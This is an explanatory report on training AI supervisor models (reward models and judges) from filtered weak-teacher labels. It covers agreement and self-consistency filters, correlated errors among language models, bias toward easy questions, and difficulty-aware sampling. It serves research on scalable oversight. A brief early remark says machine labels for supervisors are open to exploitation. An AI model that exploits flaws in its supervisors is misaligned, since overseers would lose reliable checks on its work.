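# Training AI Supervisors Only on Examples a Weak Teacher Gets Right

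## Weak teachers, stronger students and filtered labels

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a less capable source, the weak teacher. A label is the response that the training data treats as correct for an example, such as the answer to a question or a verdict on whether a piece of code works. The teacher may be a small model, a hand-written rule, a person, or a majority vote over the student's own answers. The teacher's labels, called weak labels, are sometimes wrong, so developers often filter them. They drop the examples where the teacher seems to have erred and train the student on the rest. Whether a student trained this way can get right what its teacher gets wrong matters most when the student will later judge the work of other models.

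### How a model learns from labels

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with a response, or label. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the given response more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?" Before fine-tuning, a model may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. The procedure doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones, so if the data gave Lyon as the answer, training would make Lyon more probable.

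Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they give a final answer. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked to add up all the prime numbers below 20, and its response lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time and ends with 77. A short program can compare the 77 with a stored answer, but checking the reasoning steps is much harder.

Reinforcement learning from a checked answer uses that short program. The model produces several responses of its own instead of copying a given one. The program scores each response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes those that scored 1 more probable. For code, tests can replace the stored answer. Where neither exists, as with an essay or a long piece of advice, the score has to come from a person or another model.

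### Supervisor models and the source of their labels

A supervisor is a model trained to assess what other models produce. Reward models give a response a numerical score, judges give a verdict such as which of two answers is better, and critics point out flaws. Supervisors also learn from labels, but their labels are verdicts. For the most common kind of reward model, as Lambert describes it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one a person preferred, and train the model to score that one higher. They then train other models to get high scores from it. Errors in a supervisor are therefore worse than errors in an ordinary model, because this training moves the other models toward whatever the supervisor overrates.

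Money is part of the reason for training a supervisor on labels from a source less able than the models it will judge. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model that scores every step in a chain of reasoning about cell biology, for questions such as whether turning down one gene in a line of liver cells affects the activity of another. They had 351,000 chains, and it would have been too expensive for biologists to grade the steps. Instead, language models judged each step, and a second method had a model complete the reasoning several times from a given step and counted how often it reached the known final answer. A majority vote over these sources settled the label. Chan and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such labels without further care merely learns to imitate the systematic errors of its automated teachers.

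The other part is ability, which money does not improve. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers remedies such as selecting and training reviewers more carefully and giving them better tools, and concludes that these will probably fall short because human judgement is limited. Machine labels are an alternative, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes them as brittle and open to exploitation.

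A supervisor for this kind of work therefore has to become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Burns and colleagues give a reason to think it could. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned a good deal about whether code meets a request, so the weak labels only need to indicate which of its existing abilities the task calls for. But the student could also fail to surpass its teacher, because training on a teacher's labels is training to imitate the teacher.

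### The weak-to-strong experiment

Testing which of these happens is difficult because if nobody can grade the work, nobody can tell whether the student's verdicts are right. Burns and colleagues therefore scaled the problem down. A small model stands in for the limited human, a large model is the student, and the experimenters know the true answers to the tasks.

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak teacher. Let it label a fresh set of examples that it did not see in training.
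2. Fine-tune a large model on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that this student could be expected to do.

The experimenters then test all three models on further questions, again with true answers. Burns and colleagues did this for 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward model. The students nearly always beat their teachers, though only slightly on the reward-model data.

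To compare results across tasks they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 72%, and the student trained on true labels gets 80%. The student trained on the teacher's labels has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher. When the gap is small, the PGR is sensitive to small changes in the student's accuracy. If the teacher gets 60% and the student trained on true labels gets 62%, one point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

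Wen, Qiu and colleagues still use PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from Anthropic. In one task, the model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods by hand and reached a best PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents that invented and tested its own methods reached 0.97. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise.

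A high PGR can mislead because it counts accuracy the student had before training on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a similar measure that starts from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's. In its results on a group of multiple-choice tests, the teacher scored 43.1%. The largest student in that model family scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning, 74.7% after training on unfiltered weak labels, and 81.2% after training on true labels. The student's PGR was therefore 83%, but its score on the other measure was 12%.

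PGR is also an average, so it doesn't show which questions changed. On a test of 100 questions, the student at 72% may have kept all 60 of its teacher's right answers and corrected 12 of the wrong ones, or it may have lost 10 right answers and corrected 22 wrong ones. The PGR is 0.6 in both cases, even though the student in the second case corrected far more of its teacher's errors and made 10 new ones.

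Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, large models learn from text that people wrote, so their training data already contains human-level answers to the test tasks in some form, but nothing equivalent exists for work beyond human ability. Second, that text includes a great many human mistakes but little about how a particular small model errs, so human mistakes may be easier for a large model to imitate. For a supervisor trained on human verdicts, the second difference is more troubling than the first.

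### Dropping the teacher's errors

The case for filtering is that a student can learn its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that, given unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce the teacher, mistakes included, and the PGR would be 0. Random errors form no pattern, so a student learns little from them. But if the teacher has a blind spot, meaning a kind of question it systematically gets wrong, the student can learn the pattern in those errors. For example, if a teacher always prefers the longer of two answers, the student can learn "longer is better" as easily as the truth, and perhaps more easily. Filtering out the wrong labels removes the examples that teach this false rule.

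The ideal filter would be an oracle filter, which keeps exactly the examples whose weak label is correct. If a teacher labels 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, the oracle filter keeps those 600. But it needs the true answers to do so, and those are missing. Anyone who had them would skip the teacher and train on all 1,000 questions with true labels. The oracle filter is useful in experiments as a limit for comparing practical filters, which use some observable sign in place of the truth.

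- Student-teacher agreement keeps an example when the student's own answer matches the weak label. One of the methods that the agents of Wen and colleagues found works much like this: it extracts a true-or-false signal from the student's internal activations, without using true labels, and gives very little weight to examples where the signal and the weak label conflict.
- Agreement of two teachers keeps an example when two separately trained weak models give the same answer. Chan and colleagues extend the idea to a whole panel of labellers, and also check how well the panel agrees on the 20 most similar reasoning steps.
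- Teacher confidence keeps the labels to which the teacher assigned a high probability, or for which it reports high confidence when asked. Burns and colleagues tried a strict version that kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of each class.
- Self-consistency samples one model several times on the same question and treats the most frequent answer as the label; the filter drops questions on which the samples are too divided.
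- Matching an answer key keeps a chain of reasoning only if its final answer equals the stored one, as in the method called STaR, the "self-taught reasoner".
- A trained predictor of correctness is a separate model that estimates, for each weak label, how likely it is to be right.

The answer key is also a weak label for the steps of a solution. It gives the true final answer, but faulty reasoning can end in the right number.

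Trained predictors also need true labels for some questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer, using questions with known answers from one dataset, and then applied it to others. When trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied to different multiple-choice sets, it scored a randomly chosen correct label above a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When trained on chess puzzles and applied to multiple-choice questions, it did so 56% of the time. True labels from one dataset can therefore help the predictor judge new questions in a familiar format, but they offer little help when the format is new.

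Filtering on any of these signs can keep wrong labels and discard correct ones. Purity is the share of kept examples whose label is correct, and retention is the share of all examples that the filter keeps. Raising one usually lowers the other. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small set of true labels to find the most lenient cut-off that would keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, with a margin for sampling error. The filter met the target and kept 16.1% of the pool.

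Both numbers together still do not show which questions the filter removed. If the teacher's mistakes are spread evenly, the kept examples are a smaller and cleaner version of the original set. If the mistakes are concentrated in one kind of question, a perfect filter removes that kind altogether. A filter that relies on agreement or confidence may do worse, by keeping the errors that all its sources share.

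Where the filter leaves no data, the student has no labels, right or wrong, to learn from, so its answers depend on its earlier training and on how it generalises from the questions that survived. The teacher's error rate alone does not determine how well the student does. Li and Cai (2026) show this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, even for students simple enough to analyse exactly and with no filter. In their example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest errors are of a kind the student can represent.

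## What an agreement filter keeps and what it discards

An agreement filter can compare the weak label with the answer the student gave before any training on weak labels. The quality of the labels it keeps then depends on how often each model errs and whether the two err on the same questions.

### The four cells

Each question falls into one of four cells.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
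| **Teacher right** | The answers match. The filter keeps a correct label. | The answers differ. The filter drops the question. |
| **Teacher wrong** | The answers differ. The filter drops the question. | The filter keeps a wrong label if both gave the same wrong answer, and otherwise drops the question. |

When the teacher is wrong and the student is right, their answers must differ, so the filter always drops the question. This removes a wrong label, which is the filter's purpose. But it also discards the student's right answer, and these are the only questions that could teach a model to correct the teacher's mistakes.

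The filter also drops the questions that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong, where the weak label could have corrected the student. Every remaining label matches the student's own answer, so training on these labels can make the student more confident, but no single example contradicts it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give some idea of what is lost this way. They trained students on unfiltered weak labels for 12 teacher-student pairs and 15 language tasks. These students correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the teacher got right and that a copy of the student trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from the teacher, though chance differences between the two training runs could explain part of it.

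The student needs to answer before it trains on weak labels, because that training can teach it to repeat the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their teacher on noticeably more questions than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the trained student agrees with it on 80%, they make the same errors on at least 10% of questions, and a filter that used the trained student's answers would keep those errors.

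### Purity when errors are independent

Let *a* be the teacher's accuracy, *b* the student's, and *K* the number of answer options. Suppose that the errors are independent, so that a teacher's error on a question makes a student's error no more likely, and that each model's wrong answers spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong options. Both models are right with probability *ab*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and in that case their answers match with probability 1/(*K* − 1). So

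retention = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*K* − 1)

purity = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*K* − 1))

Suppose a teacher answers 70% of 1,000 two-option questions correctly and a student answers 80% correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 560 questions and both are wrong on 60. The filter keeps all 620, because two wrong answers always match when there is only one wrong option. Of the labels it keeps, 90.3% are correct, compared with 70% without the filter.

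With five options, only a quarter of the 60 double errors match. The filter keeps 575 questions, and purity rises to 97.4%. Agreement is therefore better evidence for a multiple-choice answer than for a verdict such as "the first response is better", which can be wrong in only one way. Supervisors are usually trained on verdicts of that form.

### When both models make the same mistakes

In another case, the teacher is still 70% accurate and the student 80%, again with two options per question, but both models give the same wrong answer on 200 of the 1,000 questions. The student is right on the other 800, and the teacher is wrong on 100 of those.

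| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 700 |
| Teacher right, student wrong | 140 | 0 |
| Teacher wrong, student right | 240 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 200 |
| Questions kept | 620 | 900 |
| Purity | 90.3% | 77.8% |

Agreement has risen from 62% to 90%, but the kept data have become less accurate. With two answer options and these accuracies, more agreement always has this effect. If both models are wrong on *s* questions, they are both right on 500 + *s*, so the filter keeps 500 + 2*s*. As *s* increases, the filter keeps more questions, but a smaller share of them have correct labels.

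In the shared-error case, the kept labels are slightly less accurate than the student's own answers to all 1,000 questions (77.8% against 80%), because the student had correctly answered all 100 questions that the filter dropped.

Suppose the 200 shared errors are all of one kind, such as comparisons in which the longer answer is worse. An oracle filter would remove all 200, leaving no examples of that kind in the training data. The agreement filter keeps all 200 with the wrong label, and their share of the data rises from 20% to 22%. The student already got these comparisons wrong, and neither filter corrects that, but the agreement filter also reinforces the error.

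Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of joint error into two parts. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess. In the shared-error example, *ρ* is 0.76, the highest value these accuracies allow, because the student has only 200 errors that can overlap with the teacher's.

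Agreement data alone cannot determine *ρ*. Gorbett and colleagues show this with pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both statements, they must have made a shared error. If they both accept only the same one, their verdicts can't be used to tell whether they are both right or both wrong. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Without labels, the contradiction check could prove only 2 to 11 percentage points of that.

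### Co-training and conditional independence

The idea that two imperfect classifiers can improve each other is much older than language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to recognise the home pages of university courses, one using the words on a page and the other using the words in links pointing to it. In each round, each classifier labelled the pages it was most confident about and added them to a common training set.

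Their proof that this can work assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a page is a course page, the words on the page give no further information about the words in the links. The errors of a rule that reads only the page are then random with respect to the words in the links, so a classifier that reads only the links can average them out if it has enough data.

The rule can be very poor. Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, the word "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and half of the pages with the word are course pages. A rule that labels every page containing "handouts" as a course page misses 77% of course pages and wrongly marks 6% of the others. The theorem only requires these two rates to add up to less than 100%, which they do whenever the word makes a course page more likely than average. If the type of classifier can learn from randomly mislabelled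 data, unlabelled pages are then enough to reach any desired accuracy.

Blum and Mitchell saw the strength of this result as a reason to doubt the assumption. Co-training still worked well in their experiment. Starting from 12 labelled pages, it cut the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%, though they tested only one task, with five random splits of the data. The page classifier improved much more than the link classifier, whose error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

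A weak teacher and its student usually read the same question, so the student can also pick up on whatever misleads the teacher, such as the length of an answer or a familiar phrase. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) makes this point formally. A teacher model's label is a fixed function of the input, so its errors are not random noise, and theories of learning from noisy labels do not apply to them.

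### How correlated the errors of language models are

Measurements on language models contradict both assumptions behind the purity formula. One assumption is that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using stored answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where chance would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, where chance would give 13%. Adding options therefore helps the filter remove fewer errors than the formula suggests. In the example with independent errors, ten options should leave about 7 matching errors among the 60 double errors, but a 42% match rate would leave 25.

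*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in models' rough numerical estimates, where two models' errors correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having a wrong key, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

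Difficulty is another possible explanation, since two models that know different things could still both fail on hard questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this explanation with nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. Kohli simulated a majority vote in which the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The simulated vote scored about 94%, while the real vote scored 72%. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the humans disagreed, explained 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely.

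Models' errors also become more correlated as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. The chance term in their measure has the same form as the retention formula above. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate bands. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on their leaderboards, and it holds for newer models that act as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among five small open-weight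 judges, the correlation was 0.20.

On a second dataset, of safety preferences, the same three frontier judges averaged only 71% accuracy, and their errors correlated at 0.60. By the formula for joint error, two judges with that accuracy and error correlation would agree on about 836 of 1,000 comparisons, and 208 of the agreed verdicts would be wrong. The agreed verdicts would have a purity of 75%, only slightly better than the 71% accuracy of one judge alone.

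Weak-to-strong training pairs a strong model with a weak one, and the evidence for such pairs is more encouraging. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge. Average accuracy was 89% for the frontier judges and 66% for the small ones. With these figures, the formula gives 646 kept comparisons out of 1,000, with a purity of 92.6%. That is far above the weak judge's 66% accuracy but only 3.6 points above the strong judge's, and the filter still keeps about 48 of the strong judge's 110 errors. A teacher that guessed at random between the two options would confirm about half of those errors.

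Choosing the two models from different families helps little. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges from the same provider. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the correlation among 15 models was 0.46 across families and 0.53 within them on a mixed set of questions, and the difference nearly vanished on harder questions. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. This is because correlation accounts for only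 about half of the joint error, and the rest comes from the models' individual error rates. A developer who picks a less accurate teacher for diversity can easily lose more from the teacher's extra errors than they gain from the diversity.

A larger panel does not solve the problem either. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). Kohli's nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with that correlation could not raise the number above 2.6. Requiring all nine to agree kept 319 of 1,000 items, with a purity of 90.9%. Independent judges would have reached 99.99%. Chen adds that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole panel fails together, because two panels with identical accuracies and correlations can have different rates of joint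 failure. All 67 models in one pool missed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise figures.

Self-consistency has the most dependent votes, since they all come from one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question from the older GPT-4.1 models on graduate-level science questions. The largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. Current models make fewer errors on such questions, so the 48% figure should not be applied to them. But in a smaller check of three Claude models, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent but not the most accurate, and 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong.

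### Selection bias and the limits of reweighting

Statisticians know the general problem as sample selection bias. The examples that enter a sample differ systematically from those that do not, so a model trained on the sample learns a distorted picture. Filtering of this kind tends, for instance, to favour easy questions. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which makes each example count more if it had a low chance of being selected. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) gives the weight as

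*w* = P(kept) / P(kept | this example)

If a filter keeps 80% of the arithmetic questions and 40% of the geometry questions, each remaining geometry question gets twice the weight of an arithmetic question. This weighting corrects exactly for the filter if the selection probabilities are right and every possible example has some chance of being kept.

An agreement filter breaks the second condition. For training purposes, an example is a question paired with its correct answer. Where the teacher is wrong, that pair can never appear in the kept data, because every kept label is the teacher's, and no weighting can restore it. Nobody can tell which questions are affected, because that depends on the true answers, which nobody observed. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

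Reweighting can even undo the filter's gain in purity. Suppose the teacher from the earlier example gets all 300 questions of one recognisable kind wrong and the other 700 right, and the student errs on 20% of every kind. The filter keeps 60 questions of the first kind, all mislabelled, and 560 of the others, all labelled correctly. If a developer notices that the first kind has become rare and reweights the data to restore the original proportions, the 60 wrong labels count as much as 300 would, and the weighted purity falls from 90.3% to 70%, the teacher's accuracy before filtering.

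Astronomers had a related problem classifying variable stars, because the stars with known classes did not cover the full range of those in new surveys. *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011) describes importance weighting as unsuitable when the new data extend beyond the training data, and argues for obtaining labels for well-chosen new stars instead. A developer who uses an agreement filter could also obtain true labels, at least for the questions on which the two models disagree.

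The gap affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay loans only if it lends to them. A developer who tests a student on filtered questions has a similar problem. In the example with 200 shared errors, the student would score 100% against the kept labels before any training, although 200 of its 900 answers are wrong.

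Lang and colleagues also rule out importance weighting for examples without a weak label, because those examples have no overlap with the labelled ones. Their bounds on the student's error depend instead on whether the unlabelled and mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

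## How filtering shifts the data toward easy questions

The weak teacher answers most hard questions wrongly or inconsistently, so filtering leaves few correctly labelled examples similar to any given hard question. A filter that keeps the labels most likely to be correct therefore also favours easy questions, and it favours some topics if the teacher is better at them.

Even an oracle filter does this. Suppose a teacher labels 500 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 500 hard ones with 30% accuracy. The oracle filter keeps 450 easy questions and 150 hard ones. The hard questions' share of the data has fallen from 50% to 25%. In general, if a group *g* makes up a share *π*_g of the pool and the filter keeps a fraction *r*_g of that group, its share of the kept data is

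*π*_g *r*_g / Σ_h *π*_h *r*_h

where the sum runs over all groups. The groups can be levels of difficulty or topics.

An agreement filter shifts the data further toward easy questions, because both models have to be right. If the student gets 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right, and the models' errors are independent within each group, both are right on 405 easy questions and 90 hard ones. Hard questions then make up about 18% of the data, ignoring the few cases where both models give the same wrong answer.

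Self-consistency filters can be harsher still. For example, a filter might draw ten answers to each question and keep the question if at least seven agree. If the teacher's most common answer has a 90% chance of appearing in each sample, it appears at least seven times in 99% of cases. That falls to 17% if the chance is 50%, and to 1% if it is 30%. If all ten answers must agree, even the 90% answer passes only 35% of the time. Because the filter measures how consistent the teacher is, a question counts as easy and stays in the data even when the teacher reliably gives the same wrong answer.

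### What strict filtering did to students in mathematics

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured both the shift toward easy questions and its effect on the student. They used older models, with Llama 3 8B teaching Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 7B teaching DeepSeek 67B. They took questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5). They filtered the teacher's labels by self-consistency, using ten answers per question and a range of agreement thresholds.

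Higher thresholds gave more accurate labels, but on MATH they also lowered the mean difficulty of the kept questions from 3.48 to 2.66 and reduced counting and probability questions from 10.79% of the data to 4.31%. The students' accuracy on 500 MATH test questions changed as follows.

| Agreement required | Llama 3 student | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
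| 40% | 29.8% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 31.4% | 15.8% |
| 70% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| 80% | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 22.6% | – |

When trained only on unanimous answers, the Llama student had its most accurate labels but its worst result, below even its teacher's 23.8%. The DeepSeek teacher scored only 11.4%, and its student did best with the lowest threshold. On GSM8K, where the Llama teacher already scored 74.8%, requiring unanimous answers lowered the student's score much less, from 80.3% at the best threshold to 78.2%.

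The loss of hard questions is a plausible cause of the decline, but a stricter threshold also leaves fewer questions, and these comparisons do not hold that number fixed.

Shi and colleagues then tried to recover the questions the filter had removed. They had the improved student answer them, kept the answers that passed a second consistency filter, and added those questions and answers to the first set. They then trained a fresh copy of the original student on the combined set. This relabelling brought the mix of difficulty and topics close to that of the original data. The table gives PGR, with the student's accuracy in brackets.

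| | No filter | Best filter | Best after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 7% (75.2%) | 99% (80.3%) | 121% (81.5%) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 36% (27.2%) | 113% (34.4%) | 121% (35.2%) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 51% (62.4%) | 83% (71.1%) | 90% (72.9%) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 66% (16.8%) | 120% (21.2%) | 127% (21.8%) |

A PGR above 100% means that the student scored higher than the copy trained on true labels. For Llama 3 on MATH, that copy scored 33.2%, so the filtered student's PGR is (34.4 − 23.8) / (33.2 − 23.8), or 113%. The "ceiling" in the formula is the result of one way of training on true labels, and other training can exceed it, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found with some of their chess students.

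The ceiling was low in this case. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B scored 44.0% on MATH with worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. It also notes that human-written solutions to such problems are less detailed than model-written ones and less useful for training. The style of the teacher's solutions, as well as the filter, may therefore have contributed to the high PGRs.

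The gain from filtering is large enough to take seriously, but the further gain from relabelling is less certain. Relabelling raised Llama 3's accuracy on MATH from 34.4% to 35.2%, a difference of four questions out of 500. Shi and colleagues tried five relabelling thresholds from that starting point, and the other four all gave less than 34.4%. The table also shows the thresholds that scored best on the test questions themselves, which favours lucky results. When the researchers retested the DeepSeek students on 5,000 MATH questions, the PGR fell from 120% to 99% for the best filter and from 127% to 107% after relabelling.

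The relabelled answers also needed filtering. On GSM8K, when Shi and colleagues added all the Llama student's new answers without checking their consistency, accuracy fell in three of four cases and stayed the same in the fourth. Another round of relabelling raised the DeepSeek student's best scores again, to 73.8% on GSM8K and 22.4% on MATH. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they filtered by the teacher's confidence instead, and the gains were smaller. The larger student's PGR rose from 50% without a filter to 58% with one and 61% after relabelling.

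### Sampling hard questions more often

Developers who have an answer key can avoid much of the shift by making more attempts at hard questions. In rejection sampling, they keep only the solutions that match the key. If every question gets the same number of attempts, the easy ones end up with many solutions and the hard ones with few or none.

Tong and colleagues found this shift toward easy questions in MetaMathQA, a training set widely used at the time. It had no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest questions in the MATH training data, and questions at that level accounted for only 10.5% of its solutions to MATH questions. Yet a small open model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, could solve over 90% of 500 MATH test questions at least once in 100 attempts, and over 99% with enough attempts.

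The difference arises because a question that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt is solved at least once in *K* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1%, that probability is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. One more attempt raises it by *p*(1 − *p*)^*K*, which is largest when *p* = 1/(*K* + 1). After ten attempts, another attempt therefore helps most on questions that the model solves about one time in eleven. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calls this the Goldilocks sampling effect, and adds that questions much too hard for the budget almost never get solved, even if the developer varies how random the samples are.

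Difficulty-aware sampling, the remedy that Tong and colleagues proposed, sets a target for correct solutions instead of a fixed number of attempts.

1. Sample several solutions to each question and use the share that fail as its difficulty.
2. Set the number of correct solutions to collect. One version asks for 40 per question. Another makes the target proportional to difficulty, with up to 192 for the hardest questions and at least one for every question.
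3. Keep sampling until the question reaches its target or a cap on attempts.
4. Add the correct solutions to the original training data and fine-tune the model.

Tong and colleagues compared sampling that favours hard questions with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 solutions for each. Favouring hard questions raised Llama 3 8B's score on MATH from 39.7% to 46.6% and its average over six tests by 4.5 points, but lowered its score on the easier GSM8K by 0.6 points. The average gain was only about one point for Llama 3 70B and for a model with extensive mathematical pretraining. Tong and colleagues suggest that those models had already learned most of what they could from these questions. The sampling took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on a single A100 chip.

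Adding just one solution to each hard question in the ordinary data barely improved MATH accuracy. A filter that keeps a few hard questions for variety may therefore still leave too few to learn from.

Developers have since found ways to direct effort toward hard questions using less computation. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make two attempts at every problem, then ten at those still unsolved, then 100 at the rest. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate difficulty before the teacher has written a full solution. They slightly perturb the student's weights and measure how badly the student then predicts the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of the teacher's reasoning. They drop the easier group of questions, pick a varied selection from the rest, and generate full solutions only for those. On mathematics, 5,000 examples chosen this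 way worked as well as an existing set of 89,000.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because common methods learn by comparing several answers to the same question. If the answers are all wrong or all right, the model learns nothing from that question. *Think2Listen* (2026), which trains models on questions about audio, draws extra questions from those with past success rates above zero but below 25%, and from those of medium difficulty. It also draws some at random from the whole set, so questions the model has never solved stay in training.

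A question may have no correct samples even if it isn't hard for the model. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) drew six samples per question from four small open models. On MATH, 29% to 44% of the questions had no correct answer among the six. They then ran each model six more times without randomness, once normally and five times with one of its internal activations replaced. On GSM8K and MATH, at least one of these runs solved 10% to 23% of the questions that the samples had missed. They altered activations as a diagnostic, not as a practical way to generate data, and more ordinary samples would also have solved some of these questions. Many of the recovered questions had two plausible readings, and all six samples had followed the wrong one.

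An answer key lets a filter keep a question that the weak teacher rarely gets right, since one correct solution among hundreds is enough. Without a key, drawing more samples only gives a better estimate of the teacher's most common answer, which may be wrong.

### Can a student trained on easy questions answer hard ones?

Losing hard questions matters less if the student can apply what it learns from easy ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation, and the early evidence for it was encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained or prompted models of up to 70 billion parameters with either easy or hard examples, and then tested them on hard questions. They sorted the questions mainly by human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Their measure is

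(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

Training on easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the gain from training on hard ones. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On a test of college-level science, eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the gain and third-grade examples gave 57%.

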